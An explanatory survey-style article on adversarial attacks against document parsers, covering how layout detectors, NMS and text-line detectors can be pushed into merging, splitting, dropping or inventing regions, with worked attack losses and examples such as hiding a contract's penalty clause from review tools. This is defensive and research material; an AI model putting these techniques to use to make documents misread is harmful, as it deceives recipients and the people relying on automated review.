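# Adversarial attacks on document layout analysis and OCR, and how the damage reaches the extracted text

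## How a parser turns a page into text, and where an attacker can interfere

Document parsing converts a page image or PDF file into ordered, structured text that other software can search, summarise or query. It grew out of optical character recognition (OCR), the machine reading of printed and handwritten characters, and now also covers page structure, such as which lines belong to one paragraph, where a table ends and which column comes first. The survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as faithful transcription, in which the output contains all the visible text, notation and structure, and nothing that the image does not support.

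An adversarial attack on such a system is a deliberate change to the page that leaves it readable for people but makes the software's output wrong. Attacks on character recognition distort letters so that the software misidentifies them. Attacks on layout analysis, the step that finds the regions of a page, cause errors before character recognition begins. The extracted text may then lack a paragraph, merge two columns line by line, or contain a caption in the middle of a sentence, even though every character on the page is legible.

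In this field, a parser is the complete system that turns an image into structured text. One model, the layout detector, draws labelled boxes around regions such as paragraphs, titles, tables and figures. Other models, the recognisers, read the characters in cropped pieces of the image.

### One page, stage by stage

An example A4 page, scanned at 2,480 by 3,508 pixels, has eight regions: a running header, a title across the full width, two paragraphs in the left column, a table, its caption and a third paragraph in the right column, and a page number at the foot. A parser built from separate models handles it roughly as follows, though products differ in where they filter and sort.

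| Stage | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Layout detection | The page image, usually shrunk | Candidate boxes, each with a label and a confidence score |
| Filtering | All candidate boxes | The surviving boxes, ideally eight |
| Cropping | Surviving boxes and the original image | One piece of image per box |
| Routing | Crops and their labels | Each crop to a text, table or formula recogniser, or to none |
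| Text-line detection | A text crop | Boxes around single lines or words |
| Recognition | Line images or whole crops | Character strings, table markup, formula markup |
| Reading order | Positions of the boxes | A sequence |
| Assembly | Strings and sequence | Markdown, HTML or JSON |

On a dense page, a layout detector predicts several overlapping boxes for the same paragraph, and the parser has to remove the extras. It usually does this with non-maximum suppression (NMS), a filter that deletes a box when it overlaps a higher-scoring one too much. *Parser-Oriented Structural Refinement for a Stable Layout Interface in Document Parsing* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes problems both with and without NMS. Without the filter, duplicate boxes reach the recogniser and the output repeats text. With it, an incomplete box can outscore a better one and cause it to be deleted. For example,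 if a box that stops two lines before the end of a paragraph scores 0.81 and the complete box scores 0.79, NMS can delete the complete box, and the last two lines never reach the later stages.

During routing, the parser uses the boxes and labels to decide which recogniser receives each crop and which crops to drop. In *MinerU*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the rules for version 0.8.1 of their open-source parser. It sends text and titles to OCR, tables to a table model, and formulas to a formula model. It discards headers, footers, page numbers and page notes, so the running header and page number on the example page are dropped by design. A body paragraph wrongly labelled "footer" would also be dropped.

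The boxes also determine the order of the text. Wang and colleagues run OCR inside each detected region because OCR on a whole page sometimes reads straight across the gap between columns. After recognition, their parser deletes text blocks that lie inside an image or table box, shrinks text boxes that partly overlap, divides the page into groups of at most one column each, and sorts the groups by position. These rules work well on correct boxes but can enlarge the effect of a false one. A spurious table box around the left column would remove both paragraphs as text and leave their words to the table model. A merge, in which one predicted box covers two or more separate regions, would break the one-column assumption if it spanned both columns. Both consequences follow from the rules as written, but Wang and colleagues did not test them.

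The process also runs in one direction. A recogniser receives only a crop of the page, and the assembly stage receives only the recognisers' output strings. Li and colleagues conclude that missed or inaccurate regions can cause omissions that assembly cannot recover. The INF Team's *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) makes the same point about misclassified blocks. A misread letter is a milder problem because a spelling checker can turn "paymcnt" back into "payment", but no checker can restore a paragraph that never reached a recogniser. These arguments rest on the pipeline's design. *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (Han, Dang and colleagues, 2026) provides a measurement, finding that clean crops did not rescue the text when the boxes came from an attacked page.

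Attacks on layout analysis may also affect PDFs that store their text as characters. For such files, Wang and colleagues' parser extracts the characters with a software library, PyMuPDF, and it uses OCR for scans and for files whose embedded text comes out garbled. Layout analysis seems to run in both cases. Wang and colleagues place layout and formula detection at the start of parsing without distinguishing the two kinds of file, warn that undetected formulas garble library-extracted text as well as OCR text, and sort text lines from both with the same rules. They never state outright that the detected boxes group the embedded text, and they describe a 2024 version, so it is an inference that current releases work this way. If they do, the letters come from the file and are correct, but their grouping and order still depend on the page image, and a wrong box can scramble the text.

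### Three ways to build a parser

The oldest of the current parser designs runs separate models in sequence. *How Do Document Parsers Break?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines two examples: MinerU 2.7.6, whose layout detector is DocLayout-YOLO, and PP-StructureV3, which uses the detector RT-DETR-H. PP-StructureV3 is part of the OCR toolkit PaddleOCR 3.0 (*PaddleOCR 3.0 Technical Report*, 2025). Both parsers return a box, a category and text for each element. Engineers can test and replace each component separately, but each component passes its output to the next, and any errors can be passed along with it.

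Despite its number, *MinerU2.5* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a single model, not an earlier release of that pipeline. It is a vision-language model (a network that takes an image and a text instruction and generates text) with 1.2 billion parameters, and the parser runs it twice. In the first pass, the model receives the page as a thumbnail of 1,036 by 1,036 pixels and lists its regions, each with four coordinates, a category and a rotation. It also predicts the reading order. In the second pass, the parser crops the regions from the original image at native resolution and gives each crop to the model with a prompt that matches its category. The category also sets how strongly the software penalises repeated words, with higher penalties for paragraphs than for tables, so a wrong label changes both the prompt and the way the model generates its answer. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) still starts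 by detecting layout on a shrunken page, and adds a prompt for analysing images.

On the example page, each thumbnail pixel covers about 2.4 by 3.4 original pixels. An attacker's change has to survive that shrinking to affect the layout pass, but mostly not to affect how a crop is read.

In the remaining design, a model reads the whole page at once and generates the full transcript. Some of these models, such as dots.ocr, output boxes along with the content, while others return only Markdown. This design has no crop to misplace and no separate routing step to corrupt, but layout errors still occur. Li and colleagues report that evaluations of generative systems have found collapsed columns, omissions and wrong heading levels, as well as invented text. Plain Markdown also does not record where each passage appeared on the page, which makes it harder to trace a missing paragraph to its cause.

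The two newer designs perform almost equally well on clean pages. Li and colleagues compare published results on OmniDocBench, a benchmark with 1,651 annotated pages in its current version. The best region-by-region system, TeleOCR, scores 96.91 out of 100 overall, and the best whole-page system, OvisOCR2, scores 96.47. The older design does much worse on poor images. On a companion benchmark of re-photographed and re-scanned pages, PP-StructureV3 falls from 84.68 on scans to 37.98 on skewed pages, while every generative system in the comparison stays above 85 in all conditions. These distortions come from ordinary camera and scanner use, so the results don't show whether a system can resist an attacker who searches for the most harmful change.

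### What an attacker can change, and what an attacker knows

The attacker's instrument is an adversarial perturbation, a set of changes to pixel values chosen for their effect on the model. Adapting the notation of Han and colleagues, one can write the attacked page as

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x + M \odot \delta), \qquad |\delta| \le \epsilon$$

where $x$ is the original page with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), $\delta$ is the change, and $M$ is a mask with the value 1 where the attacker may alter a pixel and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel, and clipping keeps the result within the valid range. The bound $\epsilon$ limits the amplitude, that is, how far any pixel may move. The mask fixes the permitted location, and its size caps the footprint, the share of the page's pixels that the perturbation changes.

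A perturbation can be small in one of these respects and large in another. Han and colleagues allow an amplitude of 0.5, half the distance from black to white, which would be glaring on blank paper. But they confine it to the strokes of a visible watermark, where a reader expects grey marks, and the watermark covers about 8 per cent of the page. Chen and colleagues tested thin marks placed to touch the page's structure, covering about 0.11 per cent of the page. On the example page, that is roughly the area of a line four pixels thick running from one edge to the other. A comparison between attacks therefore needs to include all the limits.

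An attack depends just as much on what the attacker knows about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise the model's error fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit pages and inspect the output. Han and colleagues use a white-box attack that relies on the model's preprocessing and the part that turns the image into internal features, but not on the questions users will later ask about the document. Chen and colleagues need only the boxes, categories and text that a parser returns, because their audit draws its marks from a catalogue of shapes and placements and uses no gradients.

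White-box access is often a realistic assumption for document parsers, because several of the strongest ones are open. Niu and colleagues published MinerU2.5's weights, so anyone who suspects that a company runs that model can prepare an attack using their own copy. An attacker targeting a closed commercial service would have to work from its outputs alone, or craft the page on an open model and hope that the effect transfers.

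An attacker usually has one of two motives. A sender may want a document misread, for example a contract that a lawyer reads in full but a review tool extracts without its penalty clause. An owner may want to prevent automatic copying, for example a publisher whose pages should stay readable for subscribers but be useless to software that harvests text. The sender needs a particular passage to vanish or move, and the attack has to work on whichever parser the recipient uses. The owner is content with any damage, but wants it on every page and against every parser. Wrecking the whole output therefore suits the owner better than the sender, because a suspicious clerk might open the file to see why it came out empty. These scenarios are inferred from the techniques, and Han and colleagues and Chen and colleagues ran their experiments in the laboratory.

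### Telling a misread letter from a lost paragraph

A recognition error occurs when the software crops the right region but misreads its characters, such as reading "m" where the page has "rn". A layout error affects the regions themselves. When regions are missing, wrongly grouped or out of order, the result is a topology failure. The INF Team makes a similar distinction among its own parser's failures, classifying missed glyphs and fragmented formulas as single-element faults, and reading-order flips, omissions in dense text and mis-grouped regions as layout faults.

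Layout errors can look like recognition errors. A box that stops short of the margin cuts off the last letters of each line, so the output looks like poor character recognition. A box that is far too large can have the same effect in MinerU2.5, which limits crops to about 1.6 million pixels. A single box around the whole example page would reach the recogniser at less than half the original resolution in each direction. Telling the two kinds of error apart requires measures of both the boxes and the text.

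The basic measure for boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 50, share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, which gives an IoU of 0.33. A predicted box counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with a true region reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Average precision summarises, for one label, how many true regions the detector finds and how many false ones it adds as the confidence cutoff is lowered. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these scores over all labels. If a page holds two paragraphs and a table, and the detector boxes both paragraphs exactly but misses the table, average precision is 1 for text and 0 for tables, so the mAP is 0.5.

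A high score on such measures does not guarantee good text. Niu and colleagues give an example where a coarse set of boxes has perfect recall (the share of true regions found) at the 0.5 threshold, while a visibly better set, drawn line by line, gets 0.6. On their own measure, which compares page coverage pixel by pixel, the coarse boxes score 0.78 and the line-by-line boxes 0.97. A change in mAP after an attack therefore indicates that boxes moved, but the harm to the text must be checked separately.

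The character error rate (CER) is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the reference text, divided by the reference's length. If the page has "Pay 1,500 EUR" and the output has "Pay 7,500 EUR", there is one substitution in 13 characters and the CER is 0.08. The CER is low even though the amount is wrong by 6,000 EUR, because the measure gives every character the same weight.

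Text edit distance is a normalised count of the same edits, from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with nothing in common. On the clean pages of OmniDocBench, the eight leading systems that Li and colleagues tabulate score between about 0.03 and 0.04. The measure is very sensitive to text order. If the left column reads "ABCD" and the right column reads "EFGH", a parser that returns "EFGHABCD" has read every character correctly, but fixing the order takes eight edits on eight characters, so the distance is 1. The distance would be lower for real columns because they share many letters, but a high edit distance alone still doesn't show that the recogniser misread the characters. OmniDocBench reports a separate edit distance for reading order.

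## How a small change to the image alters the detected boxes

A layout detector proposes far more boxes than a page has regions. Liu and colleagues build on the D-FINE detector, which produces 300 candidates per page in their set-up, while the example page above has eight regions. The parser discards candidates whose confidence scores fall below a cutoff, and it may then run NMS on the rest.

The scores change smoothly as pixel values change, but the final set of boxes can change abruptly. With a cutoff of 0.50, a paragraph box that scores 0.51 goes on to the recogniser, while one that scores 0.49 is dropped. An attacker can therefore change the result without making a paragraph look like something else entirely, because a small shift is enough if the box's score starts near the cutoff or near the score of a competing box.

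### What the attacker optimises

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) applies the amplitude bound $\epsilon$ described above to the whole image. In the same notation, an attack on a detector $f$ is the problem

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, and $f$ returns the scored candidates before the cutoff and the filter. $L$ is the loss, a number that the attacker defines so that it falls as the boxes go wrong in the intended way. With white-box access, the attacker computes the gradient of $L$ for every pixel, moves each pixel a small step in the direction that lowers $L$, pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit, and repeats. This procedure is known as projected gradient descent.

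The attacker's choice of loss determines the kind of damage. A removal attack lowers the scores of true regions until they fall below the cutoff. An invention attack raises the score of a box where there is no region, such as a table box over blank paper. A relabelling attack leaves the box in place but changes its category, for example from paragraph to footer. A shifting attack moves the box's edges, so the box cuts off part of a paragraph or includes part of a neighbouring one.

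Merges and splits both combine these effects. To merge two columns, an attacker has to make the detector output one wide box and drop the two narrow ones. The benchmark *LED* (2026), which tests whether models can spot layout errors, defines a split as one true box broken into two or more predicted ones.

An early attack on detectors used relabelling. In 2017, most attacks targeted image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, extended the idea to detectors with a method called Dense Adversary Generation. Their target was Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies each one. The method assigns a wrong label to every proposed box and minimises

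$$L=\sum_{n}\big[f_{l_n}(x,t_n)-f_{l'_n}(x,t_n)\big]$$

where $t_n$ is a box, $f_{l_n}$ is the model's score for its correct label and $f_{l'_n}$ the score for the wrong one. Lowering $L$ pushes the correct score down and the wrong score up for all boxes together. Each step counts only the boxes that the model still labels correctly. "Background" is among the possible labels, so by this definition the method can remove an object as well as rename it.

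Xie and colleagues found that the attack could fail because changing the image also changed which boxes the detector proposed, and the detector sometimes classified the new boxes correctly. They therefore attacked many more boxes at once. They raised the NMS threshold in the proposal stage from 0.70 to 0.90, so that the filter deleted only near-identical boxes, and the average number of proposals rose from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. Almost any new box then lay within a few pixels of one they had already attacked.

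On four versions of Faster R-CNN, the attack cut mAP from 58.7–72.1 per cent to 2.0–5.9 per cent. As a control, Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the pixel changes within each perturbation. This lowered mAP by less than half a point, so the damage came from the arrangement of the changes rather than the amount of noise. They set no explicit limit on how much a pixel could change, but each step moved the most affected pixel by 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 255, with at most 150 steps. In their published example, every pixel moved by less than 10.

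These were photographs, in which objects are few and mostly separate. On a document page, regions of the same kind lie side by side, and one box around two neighbouring regions can look almost as plausible as a separate box around each.

### How NMS turns close scores into a merge or a split

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) goes through the boxes from highest score to lowest and discards any box whose intersection over union (IoU) with a box already kept exceeds a set threshold. Suppose a page has two columns of equal size with a negligible gap between them, and the detector proposes a box for each column and a wide box over both. The wide box has an IoU of 0.5 with each column box, because their intersection is one column and their union is two. The two column boxes don't overlap, so their IoU is 0.

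The scores in this table are invented, and the confidence cutoff is 0.50.

| Left | Right | Wide | NMS threshold | Boxes kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 | Left, right | Two correct boxes |
| 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.45 | Wide | Merge |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.45 | Left, right | Two correct boxes |
| 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | All three | Duplicates |
| 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.60 | Wide | Merge |
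| 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.45 | Left | Right column lost |

No score changes by more than 0.04 between the first and second rows, but the output changes from two correct boxes to one merged box. In the third row, the wide box outscores the right column's box but not the left's. The left box comes first and deletes the wide one before it can delete the right one. At this threshold, the columns therefore merge only if the wide box outscores both of their boxes.

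At a threshold of 0.60, boxes with an IoU of 0.5 don't overlap enough for any to be deleted. All three boxes remain, whatever their order, and the parser reads the text twice. An attacker can then get a clean merge only by pushing both column boxes below the confidence cutoff, which takes a much larger change in score.

The result also depends on the page geometry. If the gap between two columns is a tenth of a column wide, the IoU between one column and a box over both drops from 0.50 to 0.48. At that overlap, a suppression threshold of 0.49 leaves duplicates, while 0.45 produces a merge. With three columns, the IoU between one column and a box over all three is 0.33. If a table is nine times the size of its caption, a box around both has an IoU of 0.9 with the table and 0.1 with the caption. If that box scores higher than the table box, suppression removes the table box but keeps the caption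 box, so the parser reads the caption twice.

Non-maximum suppression can also split a paragraph. Suppose one candidate box correctly covers the whole paragraph and two others cover one half each. Each half has an IoU of 0.5 with the whole box, which is above a suppression threshold of 0.45. If the whole box scores highest, suppression removes both halves. If either half outscores the whole box, suppression removes the whole box, and the other half survives if its score clears the cutoff. Otherwise, half the paragraph is lost. A split therefore requires only one half to outscore the whole box, while a merge requires the wide box to outscore the boxes for both columns.

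NMS can discard the correct box even without an attack. In two examples from Liu and colleagues, it reduced an equation block to part of its content and split a chemical diagram into several small pieces. An attack would aim to cause such failures on pages where NMS normally keeps the correct box.

A wrong label can also change which boxes are kept if the software runs NMS separately for each category. NMS then never compares a wide box labelled "table" with two column boxes labelled "text", so it keeps all three. Under the MinerU rules described above, the false table box would remove both text boxes.

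### Detectors that can do without the filter

Some newer detectors, descended from the detection transformer DETR, learn to produce one box per region, which makes NMS optional. Training matches each true region to exactly one of the model's candidate boxes and teaches the model to give the unmatched candidates low scores.

Duplicate boxes still occur on dense pages. Liu and colleagues tested two DETR-style detectors with and without non-maximum suppression (NMS), which filters out overlapping boxes. On the document dataset DocLayNet, adding NMS raised D-FINE's precision, measured over page area, from 80.9 to 87.0 per cent, while recall slipped from 97.9 to 97.7 per cent. With a fixed recogniser processing D-FINE's output, NMS raised the overall parsing score on OmniDocBench from 89.97 to 93.24. PP-DocLayoutV3 lost more recall on the dataset D4LA, where NMS raised precision from 82.9 to 89.0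 per cent but cut recall from 94.0 to 90.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues then replaced NMS with a trained component that scores each candidate box on whether the parser should keep it.

Without NMS, a wide box can't remove two narrow ones by outscoring them. To merge the columns in the example, an attacker would have to push both narrow boxes below the cutoff or stretch one of them across the gap. That seems harder than reversing a score difference of a few hundredths. But these models score their candidate boxes jointly, so a change that raises the wide box's score may also lower the narrow boxes' scores. An attacker with white-box access could also target a trained keep-or-drop score, because it has gradients. Both points are inferences from the models' design.

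Detectors without a filter can still be attacked. Yahn (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, reports an attack that worked on all twelve detection transformers tested and cut mAP by a factor of up to 37.79. Yahn also notes that earlier attacks, prepared on Faster R-CNN for use against other detectors, perform poorly on transformers. An attacker with only a copy of an older detector may therefore have little success against a newer one. The mAP figures don't show how many boxes vanished and how many merged.

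Both layout detectors in the audit by Chen and colleagues appear to be able to run without NMS. RT-DETR belongs to the DETR family, as its name indicates. Older YOLO models rely on NMS, but DocLayout-YOLO builds on YOLOv10, which was designed to work without it. A parser's developers can still add NMS to any detector, as Liu and colleagues did, and only the code of a given release shows whether they have.

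### How text-line detectors join and cut lines

Many text-line detectors, which find single words or lines, predict a map of each pixel's probability of belonging to text rather than proposing boxes. The software then marks every pixel above a threshold, groups marked pixels that touch into connected components, and draws a box around each group. *BusiNet* (Naparstek, Azulai and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector for business documents that works this way. The detector predicts three maps, for characters, for the spaces between neighbouring characters and for special characters such as separators. It then applies a threshold to each map and combines the results to build word boxes.

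Here, too, one value near the threshold can change the number of boxes. In this invented map, the top row is one line of text, the bottom row is the next line, and the middle row is the white space between them:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.9&0.8&0.9\\0.1&0.4&0.2&0.1\\0.9&0.8&0.9&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the software finds two lines. If an attacker raises the 0.4 in the middle row to 0.6, that pixel joins all the marked pixels into one component, and the software draws a single box around both lines. If the attacker instead lowers the second value in the top row from 0.9 to 0.4, the top line splits into two parts, and each gets its own box.

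On a real page, a bridge must cross the whole white space between two lines, and a cut must cross the whole height of a line. Where the space between lines is smaller than the letters are tall, a merge needs a shorter chain of changed pixels than a split. Some detectors, such as PSENet and DBNet, make bridging harder because they first predict a shrunken core for each line, which widens the space a bridge has to cross, and then expand it. If a detector has a separate map for the spaces between characters, an attacker could try to raise that map's values in the gap between two columns to join the words on either side. These effects follow from how the detectors work, but nobody seems to have measured how much the page would have to change to produce them.

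Experiments show that the maps are sensitive. Naparstek and colleagues give an example in which a mild perturbation makes a conventionally trained detector fail completely, while a version trained on such perturbations is almost unaffected.

### Attacks that hide text from line detectors

The best-documented attack on text-line detectors changes only the background behind the letters. In *Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2023) designed it for website owners who want to stop pirates from extracting text from screenshots. The patch is a square of faint texture, typically 30 by 30 pixels, that the owner tiles across the background. The same patch can be used with any text and page size, and a partial screenshot still contains whole tiles.

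Deng and colleagues optimised the patch by tiling it behind the text in 516 screenshots of English web pages and documents and minimising the mean square of the detector's probability map. Ideally the map would be all zeros, meaning the detector finds no text, so this is a removal attack. They resized the images at random during optimisation so that the patch would work on letters of different sizes and survive zooming. A second loss made the detector's internal features for the page resemble its features for the tiled patch alone.

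The texture covers all the background between the letters, but it can darken each pixel from white by at most 30/255, or about 12 per cent of the full range. In the main setting, the background is 9 per cent darker than white on average. Deng and colleagues judged this acceptable to readers, but advised against going as far as 12 per cent.

They optimised the patch on one detector, CRAFT, and then tried it on others without access to their gradients. They compared each detector's results with its own boxes on the clean test pages, which were checked by hand. The second and third columns below give recall and precision as a fraction of their clean values. The last two columns convert these to counts, assuming each detector starts with 100 boxes, all correct.

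| Detector | Recall kept | Precision kept | Correct boxes left | Wrong boxes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT (white-box) | 0.03 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 |
| PAN++ | 0.38 | 0.78 | 38 | 11 |
| PSENet | 0.55 | 0.79 | 55 | 15 |
| EasyOCR | 0.37 | 0.37 | 37 | 63 |
| DBNet | 0.83 | 0.23 | 83 | 278 |

On CRAFT, the attack removed nearly all boxes, as its loss was designed to do. On DBNet, the same texture left most of the correct boxes in place and added almost three wrong ones for every clean box. Deng and colleagues explain that DBNet detected parts of the background as characters. An attacker who can't test the target therefore won't know in advance whether the texture will remove boxes or add false ones. The figure for PAN++ is uncertain, because another experiment in the same paper gives a recall of 0.08 for the same setting.

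The results for EasyOCR are harder to interpret because it lost about as many correct boxes as it gained wrong ones. Precision and recall can't show whether it invented boxes on blank background or shifted, merged or split existing ones, since any of these could produce that pattern. For example, two merged lines count as two misses and one wrong box, and a line cut in half counts as one miss and two wrong boxes.

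The patch also held up fairly well when the image changed. On CRAFT, strong JPEG compression (quality 50) raised the remaining recall from 0.04 to 0.21, and shrinking the page to 60 per cent of its size raised it to about 0.29. Deng and colleagues didn't test stronger shrinking, but MinerU2.5 shrinks the example page further to make its layout thumbnail, so a faint texture like this might not survive there. Tiny letters were harder to hide than normal or large ones. The paper gives examples but no measurements for the commercial services Aliyun and Baidu. Both services still located most characters but made many spelling errors, and Baidu also read text in blank areas.

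In *CMAT* (2025), Ye, Yu and colleagues built a texture that imitates natural paper and optimised it against three text detectors at once, searching for how much weight to give each. They tested it on FUNSD, a set of scanned forms, and on annual reports in English and Chinese, which makes it the closest of the attacks in this section to ordinary office documents. They report a significant drop in the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and show examples in which even a faint version of the texture hides most of the text from PSENet.

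*Universal Adversarial Watermarking for Text Image Protection via Template-based Underpainting* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to trace leaks. It uses the same removal loss to optimise two background tiles instead of one, with one representing 0 and the other 1. The pattern of tiles across the page encodes a 64-bit message that can identify who leaked a screenshot. An extra term in the loss keeps the two tiles distinguishable. With tiles of 30 by 30 pixels, Yan and colleagues recovered the message from all 100 test images. The effect on CRAFT was stable for letters of 15, 30 and 45 pixels once the tiles measured at least 20 by 20. They also warn that the earlier kind of texture depends on the detector used to make it and may transfer poorly, which fits the results on DBNet.

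In an older attack, described in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Deep Scene Text Detection*, Wu, Dai and colleagues changed the whole image imperceptibly. They attacked four detectors and Google's OCR text-detection engine. They covered both main types of detector, those that predict boxes directly and those that predict a pixel map, and concluded that both are vulnerable. Yan and colleagues describe what seems to be the same method, and say it uses a loss on the probability map and the threshold. Some detectors, including DBNet, predict a threshold for each part of the image, so an attacker can hide text either by lowering its probability or by raising the threshold it must pass.

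### Whether an attack can aim for a merge

These attacks make the detector miss regions, detect regions that don't exist, or mislabel them. Any merged or split regions are side effects that the evaluation metrics don't capture. No published attack on documents appears to optimise directly for merges or splits.

*LED* uses rules to insert merges and splits into lists of boxes, without changing the image. *Do-GOOD* (2023), which tests document-understanding models on unfamiliar input, enlarges each box and merges those that then overlap. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites two attacks that disturb the boxes of detectors and trackers in natural images, but notes that neither accounts for document layout. For layout detectors, *RoDLA* (Chen, 2024) provides 450,000 page images with twelve common kinds of damage at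 three levels of severity. The damage is realistic, but nobody optimised it against a model.

Text detectors make such errors even on unaltered images. *Feature Embedding Based Text Instance Grouping for Largely Spaced and Occluded Text Detection* addresses detectors' tendency to break one piece of text into several when the spaces in it are wide, and *TCATD* addresses false detections where two pieces of text lie close together. On a page with tight columns or loosely spaced headings, a small change to the image may therefore be enough to cause these errors.

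Writing down a suitable loss is not difficult. For the two-column example with NMS, an attacker could minimise

$$L_{\text{merge}}=\max\big(0,\;\max(s_{\text{left}},s_{\text{right}})-s_{\text{wide}}+\kappa\big)$$

where each $s$ is the score of a box and $\kappa$ is a safety margin. The loss reaches zero once the wide box leads both columns by $\kappa$. For a text-line detector, the attacker could choose a path of pixels across the white space and penalise every pixel on it whose probability is still below the threshold. Both losses work on continuous values, so the attacker never needs a gradient through NMS or through the grouping of pixels.

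This attack may not work within a small $\epsilon$. The wide box and the column boxes cover the same pixels, so a change that raises one score may raise the others too. A wide candidate also has to exist, and work by Xie and colleagues suggests that new candidates may appear as the image changes and restore the correct boxes. Merging text lines seems easier. The false regions on DBNet show that a faint texture can raise the text probability of blank background, which is what a bridge between two lines requires, although Deng and colleagues produced that effect by accident and across the whole page.

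## How wrong boxes turn legible characters into wrong text

The stages after layout detection treat a wrong box the same way whether an attacker or an ordinary mistake produced it. The effect on the text depends on the kind of error and on the parser's rules.

### Rules for telling the errors apart

*LED* defines each type of layout error by the IoU between predicted boxes and true regions. These five types matter most for the extracted text, with *LED*'s name in brackets where it differs.

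| Error | Rule |
|---|---|
| Merge | One predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.1 with each of two or more true regions |
| Split | Two or more predicted boxes each have an IoU below 0.5 with the same true region, and these values add up to at least 0.5 |
| Miss ("missing") | No predicted box has an IoU of 0.1 or more with the true region |
| False region ("hallucination") | The predicted box has an IoU of 0.1 or more with no true region |
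| Wrong label ("misclassification") | The box has an IoU of at least 0.9 with a true region but carries a different label |

The other three types are size errors (a box with the right centre but less than 0.6 or more than 1.4 times the right area), overlaps (two predicted boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1) and duplicates (several boxes that each match one region at 0.9 or better).

Under these thresholds, the error types describe where the boxes are, so the text can be better or worse than the error's name suggests. A single box around eleven paragraphs of equal size has an IoU of only 0.09 with each of them, so it counts as eleven misses and one false region, not a merge, even though all eleven paragraphs reach the recogniser. If a detector cuts a paragraph into pieces of 70 and 30 per cent, the larger piece has an IoU of 0.7, so the cut doesn't count as a split.

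The benchmark has 4,996 pages from DocLayNet, with errors inserted at rates estimated from one existing detector. Misses make up 65 per cent of the errors, false regions 15 per cent, size errors 11 per cent and wrong labels 9 per cent. Merges, splits, overlaps and duplicates together account for less than 2 per cent. Merges seem rare on unaltered pages, at least for that detector and under those rules. These rates are a poor guide to attacked pages, because an attacker can aim for an error that rarely happens by accident.

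Multimodal models given the page and its boxes aren't very good at spotting these errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models available in mid-2025, correctly judged whether a page contained any error in 64 per cent of cases. When asked to name the error in each box, it reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.44. Newer models may do better.

### One box over two columns

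Suppose a page has two columns of two lines each:

| Left column | Right column |
|---|---|
| Pay the invoice | Do not ship |
| within 30 days | before payment |

With a box around each column, the parser outputs "Pay the invoice within 30 days" and then "Do not ship before payment". Now suppose one box covers both columns. The text-line detector finds text at two heights inside the crop, and software that reads from top to bottom and left to right joins the pieces at each height:

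"Pay the invoice Do not ship within 30 days before payment"

The recogniser has read every character correctly, but the output now contains the phrase "Do not ship within 30 days", which appears in neither column and looks like a ban on shipping for a month.

The CER is high, and its value depends on the reference. The left column has 30 characters, and the output contains all of them in order plus 27 others, so the CER against that column is 27/30 = 0.90. The right column has 26 characters and the output has 31 extra ones, which gives 31/26 = 1.19. The whole page in the correct order, with a space between the columns, has 57 characters, and correcting the output takes 24 edits, which gives 24/57 = 0.42. An engineer who saw only these figures might well start by replacing the recogniser.

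Merging two paragraphs that lie one above the other does much less damage. The software still reads them in the right order, and the output loses only the break between them. A heading merged with the paragraph below it would no longer be marked as a heading, but its words would stay in place. Even a box over two columns may do no harm if the recogniser is a vision-language model that detects the gap and reads one column at a time, though this is an inference from how such models work.

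Digitisation projects already face this failure. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) included magazine and newspaper pages in its tests because wrong column detection interleaves the text of neighbouring columns. It also tested correcting the extracted text with a language model, but over the whole collection this brought no systematic improvement and often damaged accurate text. Interleaved columns should be especially hard to correct this way, since every word is spelled correctly.

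### Harmless and harmful splits

If a detector splits the left column between its two lines, one box holds "Pay the invoice" and the other holds "within 30 days". As long as the parser keeps the boxes in order, the text is unchanged, apart perhaps from an extra line break.

Box-based scores can fall sharply after this harmless change. *MOTe error* (Bourne, Simbeye and Govia, 2026) generated 450 pages with known character positions and scored a correct set of line boxes against a correct set of paragraph boxes. The extracted text was perfect by design, but the average F1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 0.07. An attack that only made a detector switch from paragraphs to lines could therefore greatly lower detection scores while leaving the text intact.

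A cut in the other direction is harmful. Suppose the detector splits the left column vertically, so that one box holds "Pay the" and "within 30" and the other holds "invoice" and "days". The parser reads each box in turn and outputs "Pay the within 30 invoice days". The cut falls between words and damages no characters, but correcting the order takes 15 edits on 30 characters, a CER of 0.50. If the cut ran through "invoice", the recogniser would also have to read two fragments of the word.

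A horizontal cut can also do damage if it runs through a line of text instead of the space between lines. One crop then contains the tops of the letters and the other contains the bottoms. The recogniser may return two garbled lines, one garbled line or nothing. The result looks like poor character recognition, although the letters on the page are clear.

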